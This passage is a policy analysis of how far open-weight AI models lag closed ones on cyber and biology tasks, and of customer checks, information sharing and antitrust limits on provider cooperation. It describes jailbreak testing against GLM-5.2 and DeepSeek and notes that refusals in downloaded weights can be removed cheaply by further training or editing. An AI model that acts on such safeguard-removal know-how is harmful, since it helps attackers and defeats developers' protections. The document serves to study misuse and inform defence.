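Even for a single model, the lag varies with the test. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) reports that GLM-5.2 matched a closed model only 3.4 months older on a different general index. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a lag of about seven months for open-weight models on a test of reasoning about furniture assembly. AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other skills from its cyber results, and none of these figures measures, for example, the lag in planning a biological attack.

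Developers' own claims are less reliable. Zhipu said GLM-5.2's coding ability was roughly between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but the model did much worse than the older Opus 4.6 on a private software test that CAISI wrote.

### Newer models and Chinese restrictions

Zhipu's next model, GLM-5.3, came out within weeks of AISI's estimate. *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (Axios, 2026) reported in mid-August that the company would hold back the model's files for two weeks to strengthen its safety controls. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) compares GLM-5.3 with Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced in April. One of the tests was ExploitBench, in which models build exploits for known flaws in the engine that runs web code in Google's Chrome browser. GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit in 50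 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56 (Kumari, 2026, *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*), a difference that could easily be chance.

Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with Zhipu and favours restrictions on Chinese AI companies. CAISI separately called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model to date, but that doesn't show that it equals Mythos Preview.

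The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House committee on China, says it's no longer safe to assume that Chinese models are six months behind in cybersecurity. The report relies on the same Anthropic comparison, so it adds little independent evidence. That comparison implies a lag of four to five months, within the range AISI had already measured. By August Anthropic had moved on to Mythos 5. Qian notes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that evaluations over the past year have consistently put Chinese models behind American ones.

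Colville reports in *Closing in on Mythos 5* that by November a new Moonshot model had come within a few points of Mythos 5 on one important cyber benchmark, about five months after Mythos 5 appeared. Moonshot had removed dangerous cyber material from the model's training data.

Chinese developers may also make fewer of their best models available to download. *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* (Ding and Anderson, November 2026) reported that Alibaba had released its latest flagship Qwen model without making the model files available to download, and that Tencent had reduced the hacking skills of its Hy4 model before release. In October, China's commerce ministry had proposed banning the export of AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure, government networks or military targets. Models that the ministry considers "world-leading" could also face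 limits on use abroad. If China adopts and enforces these rules, the lag for new downloadable models could grow again. The rules wouldn't affect GLM-5.3 or the other models that people have already downloaded.

### How the alternatives respond to harmful requests

A capable model is a poor substitute if it refuses the same requests. In September 2025, CAISI tested DeepSeek's models on overtly malicious requests, using a common jailbreaking technique. NIST, CAISI's parent agency, reports that the most secure DeepSeek model answered 94% of the requests, compared with 8% for the American reference models.

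CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 the next summer were more mixed. CAISI tried 30 requests that openly stated a malicious or unauthorised purpose, and the model refused most of them, even when CAISI used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. But the model refused none of the ten exploit-building tasks that stated no such purpose. It also answered more of the sensitive biology questions than American models did, and in more detail, though it answered fewer than other Chinese models did. CAISI didn't check whether the biology answers were correct, so we can't tell how useful they would have been.

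UK AISI and CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 together in July 2026. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting exploits or attacks on simulated networks. It gives no refusal rates for comparison with the American models, whose filters the institutes had switched off to measure their full ability.

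CAISI calls its results for GLM-5.2 a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model, because it only tested different prompts. Anyone who has the files can remove the safeguards altogether. The download doesn't include the provider's filters, so its only safeguard is the model's trained tendency to refuse. That tendency is stored in its weights, the billions of numbers that also hold the model's knowledge and skills. The developer created it by adjusting those numbers, and others can remove it by adjusting them again, through further training or direct editing.

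Removing the safeguards need not damage the model's other abilities much. Kumari reports that Anthropic's researchers weakened GLM-5.3's refusals and found that it could still do most normal tasks. The House Homeland Security Committee says removing the safeguards costs a few thousand dollars in computing.

Developers can instead leave dangerous material out of the training data. Users find this harder to reverse because they have to supply the missing knowledge. Xiaojian Li, who founded the AI safety company Fangcun AI, told Ding and Anderson that this method balances cost and effectiveness well but isn't perfect. Moonshot's result against Mythos 5 suggests that leaving material out works less well for hacking, presumably because a model good at programming can work out much of what the developer removed.

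Criminals already use these models. Researchers at the security company CrowdStrike said that hackers had used a DeepSeek model in attacks on organisations in 14 countries. In the autumn of 2026, an attacker broke into several large South Korean banks and other financial institutions, reportedly with an open-source Chinese hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. But these cases are weak evidence of how many blocked users switch, because neither shows that the attackers had tried a stricter provider first. They may have preferred DeepSeek because it was cheap and private.

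### What a few months' delay is worth

If anyone can download a similar model within half a year, the value of a provider restricting its own depends on what defenders do in the meantime. Fasano and colleagues write that Anthropic's Project Glasswing helped selected defenders find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software before attackers had a comparable model.

After defenders find a flaw, somebody has to repair it and users have to install the repair. Suppose defenders find 10,000 flaws on the first day and repair 15% of the remaining ones each month. About 5,200 flaws would still be open after four months, and about 2,700 after eight. Four extra months would therefore roughly halve the number of flaws that an attacker with the new model could use. Hospital equipment that nobody updates would stay vulnerable however long the lag was.

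Delay is less useful where defences take years to build. A vaccine factory can't be built in a few months, and people can't be protected from a pathogen as quickly as software can be patched. If a model could help someone make a dangerous pathogen, a five-month delay before an equivalent became downloadable would prevent few of the deaths the pathogen might eventually cause. The best argument for controls in this case is that they keep attackers from using the most capable model at any given time, since downloadable models lag behind each new release. But that stops helping once a downloadable model is good enough for the attack.

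A lag lowers r, the usefulness of the alternative in the substitution formula, most for tasks that only the newest models can do. For example, AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 on 41 ExploitBench flaws, and it never reached arbitrary code execution, the most serious outcome, in which an attacker can run any program on the target. The most cyber-capable models reached it for 20 of the 41 on average. Kimi K3 would have been of very little use to an attacker who needed such an exploit, so r was close to zero.

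On "The Last Ones", Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the best closed models succeeded in six or seven. If usefulness is proportional to the success rate, r was about 0.15, though one success in ten attempts gives a very uncertain estimate. An attacker can also try again, so this figure understates the weaker model's usefulness. The simulated network had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so all the models would probably succeed less often against a well-run company.

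The figures also go out of date quickly. Moonshot planned to release Kimi K3's files by 27 July, and about a month later GLM-5.3 could build complete exploits on the same benchmark. For that task, r rose from nearly zero to a substantial value in one summer. A provider that bases a decision on what attackers can download has to keep measuring it. The provider's own account controls also affect what attackers can download, since part of the Chinese models' progress may come from distillation.

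### The hardware a large model needs

The best open-weight models are free to download, but running them costs money and takes hardware that few amateurs own. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on rented cloud servers with Nvidia's H200, B200 and B300 chips, which are made for data centres. A model with 700 billion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up about 700 gigabytes. Five H200 chips, with 141 gigabytes of memory each, could hold it but would have almost no room left for the text it is working on.

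This is an obstacle only for people who want to run the model at home. On DeepSeek's own service, an attempt at one of AISI's simulated network attacks would cost about $1.19, compared with roughly $85 for the Claude models that AISI tested. Smaller models can also be enough. Anthropic's researchers gave GLM-5.3-Flash, a lighter version of Zhipu's model, public information about two known flaws. The model combined them into a working exploit for $20.40 at Zhipu's prices, with 20 minutes of human attention.

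A user who wants both a large model and privacy will probably rent chips from a cloud company, which provides a private machine without the user having to buy one. The cloud company is then the only business that can check who the user is.

### Screening the customers of cloud companies

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed that the US government require cloud companies to keep records, report high-risk customers to the government, and verify the identity of customers who use more than a certain amount of computing power. The threshold would change as technology improved, so that it wouldn't burden ordinary customers. Egan and Heim were mainly concerned with who could train the most advanced models. At the time, export controls stopped Chinese companies from buying the best American chips, but not from renting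 them. Egan and Heim argued that controlling rented computing is more precise than controlling chip sales, because a cloud company can limit how much a customer uses and cut off access at any time.

In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed a rule that would require American cloud companies to verify the identity of their foreign customers and make sure that their foreign resellers did the same. The companies would also have to report when a foreign customer trained a large AI model that could help with malicious cyber activity. The identity requirement came from a 2021 executive order and the reporting requirement from a 2023 one. The department had not issued a final rule when President Trump revoked the 2023 order in January 2025, and the proposal appears to have stalled since. The revocation did not affect the 2021 order, so the department could still finalize the identity requirement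 without the reporting requirement.

Even a finished rule would miss most of the users discussed here. Reporting would apply to training a model, which takes vastly more computing than using one. The 2023 order set its initial threshold at 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Running a model takes about two operations per active weight for each token, a word or piece of a word. If a model uses 40 billion of its weights at a time, an attempt at a simulated network attack with AISI's limit of 100 million tokens takes

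2 × 40 billion × 100 million = 8 × 10¹⁸ operations

That is about 12 million times below the threshold. A threshold low enough to catch this attacker would also catch universities, start-ups and many hobbyists, and nearly all the reports would concern innocent people.

The identity checks would apply regardless of how much computing a customer used, but only to foreigners. An attacker could avoid them by using an American front company or a stolen American identity, or by renting from a cloud company in another country, which the rule wouldn't cover unless it was reselling an American service. A cloud company that rents out a private machine usually sees the payments and the hours of use, but not what the customer asks the model. The checks could help the police trace an attack back to a customer, but the cloud company would seldom learn from them that an attack was under way. A company that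 hosts an open-weight model and charges per request is in a much better position, because it can filter requests and keep logs as OpenAI does.

### Internet search as an alternative

A user whom a provider refuses may not need another model, because an ordinary internet search might be enough. Hong and colleagues (2026) ran a randomised trial of how much chatbots add to such a search, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted tasks that together resemble the work of making a virus from its genetic material. Of these, 77 could use AI models as well as the internet, and the other 76 had only the internet.

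Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks. The largest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, but it fell just short of statistical significance. Combining the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62.

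In the substitution formula, the internet is the alternative and r is one divided by that ratio. The central estimate gives an r of about 0.7, so keeping these novices away from chatbots would have prevented about 30% of their successes on a typical task. The range for r runs from about 0.4, where the restriction would prevent roughly 60% of successes, to about 1.35, where the novices would do better without AI.

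The result for the whole sequence is even less certain because only nine people finished. It is compatible with AI cutting the completion rate to about a fifth or nearly tripling it. If AI made success on each of three independent tasks 1.4 times as likely, a novice would be about 2.7 times as likely to complete all three, and a trial of this size could easily miss that increase.

The trial is therefore good evidence against the idea that mid-2025 chatbots could turn most novices into competent virologists in a few weeks. It's much weaker evidence that the chatbots made no difference, and it doesn't cover trained biologists, who may ask better questions and recognise a wrong answer. Models have also improved considerably since then. If today's best models help novices more than those of 2025 did, the internet has become a poorer substitute for them, and restricting access would prevent more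 than these results suggest.

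## Agreements among competing providers

If one provider refuses a user, the user can often get nearly the same help from another. No provider can change that alone, but several could together by checking the same kinds of customers equally strictly or by warning each other about accounts they have banned. However, they compete for customers, and antitrust law limits what competitors may agree on.

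### Why rivals may end up laxer than they want to be

Two hypothetical providers, A and B, have similar models. A strict provider checks everyone who asks for its most dangerous capabilities, and a lax one sells to almost anybody. Checks cost money and annoy honest customers, some of whom leave for a lax rival. But misuse hurts both companies, through lawsuits, hostile legislation and harm that their staff would hate to have caused. The payoffs in this table are invented, and A's comes first in each pair.

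| | B is strict | B is lax |
|---|---|---|
| **A is strict** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A is lax** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B is strict, A gets 4 by being lax and 3 by being strict. If B is lax, A gets 2 by being lax and 1 by being strict. A therefore does better by being lax whatever B does, and the same goes for B. Both end up with 2, though each would get 3 if both were strict. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

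Real companies meet this choice again and again. Suppose they choose every quarter, and each values next quarter's payoff at a fraction δ of this quarter's, the following one at δ², and so on. Each stays strict until the other is lax, and is then lax for good. A company that keeps to this gets 3 every quarter, worth 3 / (1 − δ) in total. One that cheats gets 4 once and 2 in every later quarter. Staying strict is at least as good if

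3 / (1 − δ) ≥ 4 + 2δ / (1 − δ), which simplifies to δ ≥ 1/2

With δ at 0.8, staying strict is worth 15 and cheating 12. With δ at 0.3, cheating wins by about 4.9 to 4.3.

The threshold of one half, which a company that expects to be in business for years would probably meet, assumes that B notices A's cheating within a quarter. If B takes a year to notice, A collects the payoff of 4 in four quarters, and δ has to be at least 0.84. Providers can't easily see how carefully a rival checks its customers, so they'd need audits or shared reports to make the threat of retaliation credible. Permanent laxity on both sides is also stable, so repeated dealings make strictness possible but don't guarantee it. A company that expects one firm to win the whole market soon will also give later quarters very little weight.

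Askell, Brundage and Hadfield made a broader version of this argument in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), when all three worked at OpenAI. They thought the usual incentives to make products safe were weaker in AI. Customers can't easily tell how safe a complex model is, so they can't reward the safer company. Much of the harm also falls on people who never bought the product and so can't respond by cancelling a subscription. For example, a hospital could lose its records to an AI-assisted break-in without being a customer of the AI company.

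Askell and her colleagues list five conditions that help companies cooperate. Four correspond to numbers in the table: both companies gain a lot from cooperating (3), a company loses little by being strict alone (1), it gains little by exploiting a strict rival (4), and both suffer badly if neither is strict (2). The fifth is that each company trusts the other to do its part.

Askell and colleagues acknowledge that much depends on their assumptions. Followers can learn from a leader's research and mistakes, so being first may be worth less than companies think. If so, the payoff of 4 is too high. Askell and colleagues also mostly assume that companies care only about profit, not because they believe it but to study a bad case. Their argument concerns responsible development in general, and nobody has measured these payoffs for customer checks.

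The game offers a reason to keep an agreement narrow. For the agreement to hold, δ must be at least the gain from cheating once, divided by the difference between the cheat's payoff and the payoff when both companies are lax. With the table's numbers, that is (4 − 3) / (4 − 2), or one half. If the agreement covers only capabilities that few honest customers need, a company that cheats might earn 3.2 instead of 4, and the minimum δ would fall to one sixth.

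### What a narrow agreement could cover

Providers could start by sharing indicators of abuse, which are traces that help another company recognise the same operation, such as a server's address, a stolen card number, a pattern in how accounts sign up, or a piece of malware. Anthropic called for this kind of coordination in its February 2026 report on distillation. In Khilar's experiments, a few accounts identified by other means made it much easier to find the rest of a network, which suggests that sharing indicators would help.

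Suppose someone banned by one provider tries three others, and each has an independent 50% chance of recognising them. The chance that at least one lets them in is 87.5%. If shared indicators raise each provider's chance of recognition to 90%, that falls to about 27%. An operator with new cards, servers and recruits would get in much more often, so sharing helps most against people who reuse theirs.

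A company that receives an indicator should know where it came from, how strong the evidence is and when it expires. The expiry date matters because an address used by a criminal in March may belong to a school in May. The source matters because if A warns B, and B passes the warning to C, C may hear from both and count the same evidence twice. Companies also have to share indicators without revealing their customer lists. An ordinary hash (a one-way code) isn't enough to protect card numbers, because there are few enough possible numbers for a computer to try them all.

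The companies could also agree on minimum checks for the most dangerous capabilities. For example, before supplying working exploits, each might have to find out who the customer is and whether the target's owner has given permission. They would not need to agree on prices, release dates or how to treat ordinary users, and any company could be stricter.

If providers reported incidents in a common format, it would be easier to see whether they were keeping to the agreement. Ban totals don't distinguish a spammer's tenth account from a spy network. Providers could use a shared form to record what the user was trying to do, which control caught them and how long it took to catch them. A neutral office could combine the reports and publish totals.

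Companies will report less if a report can be used to punish them. In November 2026, Australia announced plans to make developers of the most advanced models notify the government of incidents rapidly. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), a law firm's summary, notes that the announcement didn't address limits on how the authorities could use what companies disclose, but a government review released the same day recommended exploring protections for those who report incidents and near misses. Too much protection would let a careless company escape the consequences by reporting its own failures, so the protection might cover the report but not the underlying conduct.

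### Banks and DNA makers

American banks already share suspicions about customers. Section 314(b) of the USA PATRIOT Act, which Congress passed after the September 2001 attacks, lets financial institutions exchange information about possible money laundering or terrorist financing. A bank first registers with the Treasury's financial-crime office and checks that the other bank has registered too. It can then ask the other bank, for instance, where the money in a suspicious transfer came from. It may use the answer to report the customer or to decide whether to keep the account, but not to win business. The law protects banks that follow these rules from lawsuits over the sharing.

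Like an AI provider, a bank sees only part of what a person is doing. One bank may see cash arriving in small amounts while another sees it leave the country. The arrangement addresses this problem by letting banks share what they see, which the Treasury says helps them write more complete reports. This doesn't show that sharing prevents crime, and the Cato Institute's figures on bank reports are a reason not to judge the arrangement by the number of reports. Participation is voluntary, so a bank's question may go unanswered. Banks also don't have to tell customers that they have shared information.

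Five gene-synthesis companies, which make DNA to order from sequences that customers send them, founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium in 2009. Members compare ordered sequences with a database of dangerous organisms, check who the customer is, and question or refuse worrying orders. The consortium has estimated that its members have about 80% of the world's commercial capacity. That is a large share for a voluntary scheme, since each member pays for checks that a competitor could skip.

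But belonging to the consortium doesn't guarantee that a company's checks work. Rey Edison, Shay Toner and Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology reported in 2024 that they had used simple disguises to order fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers, and 36 had sent them. A customer can also split a sequence among several suppliers, much as an attacker can split a project among several AI accounts, so that each supplier may see too little to be suspicious. The consortium also can't do anything about suppliers that don't join.

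AI providers could learn from the banks how a law can permit sharing for a stated purpose and protect those who do it. The DNA makers show that rivals will accept a minimum standard, and that someone has to test it by placing fake orders. An agreement among AI providers would need similar tests, in which a red team applies to each provider with false credentials or splits one forbidden project among them.

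### What the companies and governments had agreed by December 2026

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for the safety of the most advanced models, in July 2023. Amazon and Meta joined later. In March 2025 the Forum announced that all its members had signed an agreement to share information about weaknesses (such as new jailbreaks), threats (such as attempts to gain unauthorised access) and dangerous capabilities. The agreement is the closest the industry has come to the first part of a narrow agreement. But it's only partly about users, because a company that hears of a jailbreak can repair its filter without learning who used it. It also doesn't commit members to any common check on customers.

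The three largest developers of closed models began working together more closely in 2026. In September, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, said the company had been cooperating with Google DeepMind and Anthropic on safety for several weeks (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety*). He compared this to aviation, where competing companies have cooperated on safety for decades. The comparison works better for accidents than for misuse, because airlines can learn from a crash by studying the aircraft, but a provider investigating misuse has to look at a customer's conversations.

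On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers. Companies are to monitor their models' capabilities and behavior, have an internal team and then an outside auditor check that this monitoring works, and put an independent board committee in charge of all three layers. The monitoring should cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and keep models from breaking into other systems.

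Those commitments are about models, and the Accord has no rules on whom a provider should serve, what identity documents to ask for or when to warn a rival about a customer. It is also voluntary, although Trump called it morally binding. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to work out standards, so they could take up customer checks later.

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have planned a joint organisation, tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. They were already discussing it when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for coordination in an essay on 12 September, according to The Information's *Inside the AI Industry’s Behind-the-Scenes Push to Police Itself*. OpenAI confirmed the work on 15 September, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The companies hoped to launch the organisation,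 without government oversight, at the end of 2026 or early in 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. By 4 December no established news outlet had reported a launch, so it was probably still a plan.

The model for the new body is FINRA, which regulates American brokerage firms and is run by the industry. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) notes that the new body's enforcement powers remain undefined. This gap is important because the law requires most brokers that deal with the public to join FINRA, FINRA can fine or expel them, and a government agency supervises it. A body that companies can leave whenever they like has much less power over them. In the terms of the game, such a body could help A find out that B had cheated, but A might only be able to punish B by becoming lax as well.

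*报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, 李's summary of The Information's reporting for a Chinese financial news site, gives the fullest account of the plan. The body would support outside testing before release, write rules for reporting safety and security incidents, work out how companies should carry out their earlier voluntary promises, and accredit auditors. The planners hadn't decided whether it should test models itself or leave that to CAISI. These tasks mainly concern models, though the incident rules could also cover misuse by customers if the members chose to include it.

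李 also reports that the White House had drafted an order to create a joint public-private regulator, but the order stalled after Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang publicly opposed new controls. Officials then told the three companies to agree among themselves first. Zuckerberg and Huang signed the Accord five days after The Information's report. They may have found the Accord easier to accept because nobody can enforce it.

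Several other initiatives fall between company and government action. One is Gold Eagle, which the White House announced in July 2026 as a clearinghouse for security flaws found with AI (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). It can help software makers repair flaws before attackers exploit them, whichever model the attackers use, but its list of flaws doesn't identify who is looking for them.

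In November, ten AI companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Mistral and Cohere, signed the "Paris call for AI safety and security" with six governments. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* lists promises to allow some independent testing, give early warnings and shut systems down when things go wrong. The signatories also promised common technical standards, but it was unclear how anyone would enforce them.

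The newest document is the Dumfries House Principles, which King Charles launched with industry executives on 4 December. The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026) quotes one principle, that developers and deployers should share "a proportionate responsibility for foreseeable harms". A reseller or cloud platform would presumably count as a deployer, so the principle would apply to access routes that a developer can't see. But it doesn't specify what either party must check, and its backers did not design it as regulation.

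| Arrangement | Position in early December 2026 | Mainly about users or models? |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum sharing agreement | Announced in 2025, voluntary | Both |
| White House Accord | Signed in September, voluntary | Models |
| Standards Authority for Frontier AI | Planned, no confirmed launch | Models |
| Gold Eagle | Announced in July | Software flaws |
| Paris call | Signed in November, voluntary | Models, though warnings might include misuse |
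| Banks–Schiff antitrust exemption | Reportedly part of an unfinished defence bill | Users, at least partly |
| FRONTIER Act | Not law | Models |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Privately circulated | Models |

The Banks–Schiff proposal, named after two senators, is the most relevant to customer misuse. According to Kitson, it would let companies share data about cyberattacks, biological threats and spying by China, and would exempt that sharing from antitrust law. This is roughly what section 314(b) permits for banks. The proposal was reportedly part of the annual defence bill in September, but Congress was still arguing over the bill's final contents at the start of December, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

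The larger AI bills contain little about customers. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House in July, would require developers of the most capable models to plan for severe risks, report safety incidents and submit to independent review, according to Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. One of its two authors was rewriting it in November and might continue without the other. Anthropic's draft bill would require evaluators registered with the Commerce Department to report an imminent risk within 72 hours, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. Both bills would create a common channel for reporting incidents, which a later rule could extend to misuse. Some states already require reports. California has required large developers to report critical incidents since January 2026, according to Tam, in *United States*.

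After a summit with China in September, the US government announced a channel for AI incidents and a continuing dialogue, Axios reported. Such a channel could carry an urgent warning about an attack, but it does not oblige either country to investigate a suspicious customer for the other. Police would need that help when a provider is hosted in an adversary's country.

### Whether antitrust law forbids it

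On 18 September 2026, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. They accuse the companies of illegally agreeing to slow the development of AI, which would make their subscriptions less valuable, and they want to represent paying subscribers across the country. The complaint relies heavily on the events of 12 September, when Amodei published his essay and OpenAI's Sam Altman, SpaceXAI's Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis expressed support. It also cites a July statement by senior staff about the competitive pressure not to slow down alone, according to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026).

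The plaintiffs argue that competitors may not "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous", according to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*. They have a serious precedent in a 1978 Supreme Court decision, which rejected a professional society's ban on competitive bidding among engineers even though the society defended the ban as a protection for public safety. A good motive doesn't by itself excuse an agreement to compete less. The plaintiffs would still have to prove that three executives who publicly support a rival's essay have made an agreement with him.

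This lawsuit is about the pace of development, whereas telling a rival that someone is using a stolen card to buy accounts doesn't slow research or raise prices. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said in 2014 that properly designed sharing of cyber-threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. An agreement on minimum checks is harder to defend because it amounts to a joint decision not to sell something to certain people. A court would probably weigh the protection the checks offer against the business they prevent. The outcome is hard to predict for, say, a rule that shut independent security researchers out of every leading model.

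The companies have made their position harder by asking for so much. *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reports that they approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. Amodei's essay had asked only for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". An exemption for listed kinds of abuse data, with records that officials can inspect, would be easier to justify than either.

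Companies also have two options that don't require an exemption. They can ask the government to set the minimum, and Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) notes that the plaintiffs don't object to that. Or each can publish its own checks, have them audited and see whether others follow. American law allows competitors to act alike if they decide separately. The strategy in the repeated game works without a contract, as long as each company can see what the other is doing. However, a private understanding to follow it could count as an agreement.

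### Shared blacklists and mistaken bans

Providers already ban innocent customers by mistake, and a shared blacklist would spread each mistake to the whole industry. If four providers each wrongly ban one innocent user in 1,000, and their errors are independent, the chance that all four ban the same innocent person is one in a trillion. If every provider automatically copies every ban, the chance rises to about four in 1,000. Among 100 million innocent people, about 400,000 would be locked out of all four services. The one-in-a-trillion figure is too low because real errors aren't independent (the same VPN may look suspicious to every provider), but copying bans would still lock out far more people.

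Companies should share evidence rather than verdicts. If company A warned company B about an account, B would look at it more closely, but would ban it only for something B had found or could check. This would take time, and some abusers would exploit the delay. The delay hardly matters for a suspected spammer. If the evidence points to work on a pathogen, B could immediately suspend the account's access to the dangerous capability and leave the rest of the account open while it investigates.

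People also need a way to correct the record, and American credit law is a better model for this than section 314(b). A lender that rejects someone because of a credit report has to tell them so and name the agency that supplied the report, and the applicant can then dispute mistakes in it. An AI provider could do the same in most cases. Spies would learn something from such a notice, so where spying is suspected, an independent reviewer might have to see the evidence on the customer's behalf. When a ban turns out to be wrong, the provider that issued the warning should have to tell every recipient that it is withdrawn.

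### Who gains from the rules

Rules written by the largest companies may favor them. Checks that cost $5 million a year would take 10% of revenue at a company that earns $50 million, and 0.025% at one that earns $20 billion. The Trump administration voiced the same suspicion in its "moat-digging" remark. 李 reports that some people in the industry fear the planned standards body will raise barriers for competitors, especially developers of open-weight models, who might have no part in writing the standards. Meta and many of those developers weren't expected to be in the first round of evaluations.

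Stopping distillation may keep dangerous skills from spreading, but it also protects the members' most valuable property from cheaper competitors, which makes it harder to dismiss the suspicion that they are acting to limit competition. If the big providers shared indicators of distillation, a start-up accused by one of them could lose access to all of them. An agreement would be easier to trust if it dealt with physical harm and computer break-ins separately from commercial copying, and if someone other than a competitor heard the start-up's side.

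Small companies could be exempted, but blocked attackers could then move to a small company that hosts a dangerous open-weight model. The framework behind Anthropic's bill covers developers of very large models only if their annual AI revenue is above $500 million or their annual AI research budget is above $1 billion, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). For customer checks, it makes more sense to base the rule on the model's capability and reduce the cost of complying. The larger companies could pay for a verification service that any provider can use. Shared indicators might help small providers most, because they have fewer investigators and see less abuse themselves.

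### Companies and states that stay outside

An agreement averts less harm when a company stays outside it, as the substitution formula predicts, and is also harder to keep. Suppose a third company stays lax and takes enough customers that A and B each get 2.5 from being strict together, instead of 3. If the other payoffs stay the same, δ, the weight they put on the future, must now be at least 0.75 for the agreement to hold. If being strict together is worth only 2, the companies do just as well when both are lax, so no δ below one will sustain the agreement.

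This is a strong argument against a wide agreement among a few American companies. If they all made ordinary coding help harder to get, customers would move to downloadable Chinese models within days. The argument is weaker for capabilities that outsiders don't yet have or have their own reasons to restrict. Members could also write an end date into each rule, and drop a check once an attacker can download an equally useful model.

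Neither the American nor the Chinese government signed the Paris call, nor did Google or Meta. But China's proposed limits on exporting AI hacking tools show that a state can restrict the same capability for its own reasons. Cooperation among states looks most plausible on contagious pathogens, where a release would hurt everybody, which is what Askell and her colleagues mean by a high shared loss. Theft from foreign companies is nearly the opposite case. A state whose contractors do the stealing gains from being lax, and an agreement among American providers to be strict gives it no reason to change.
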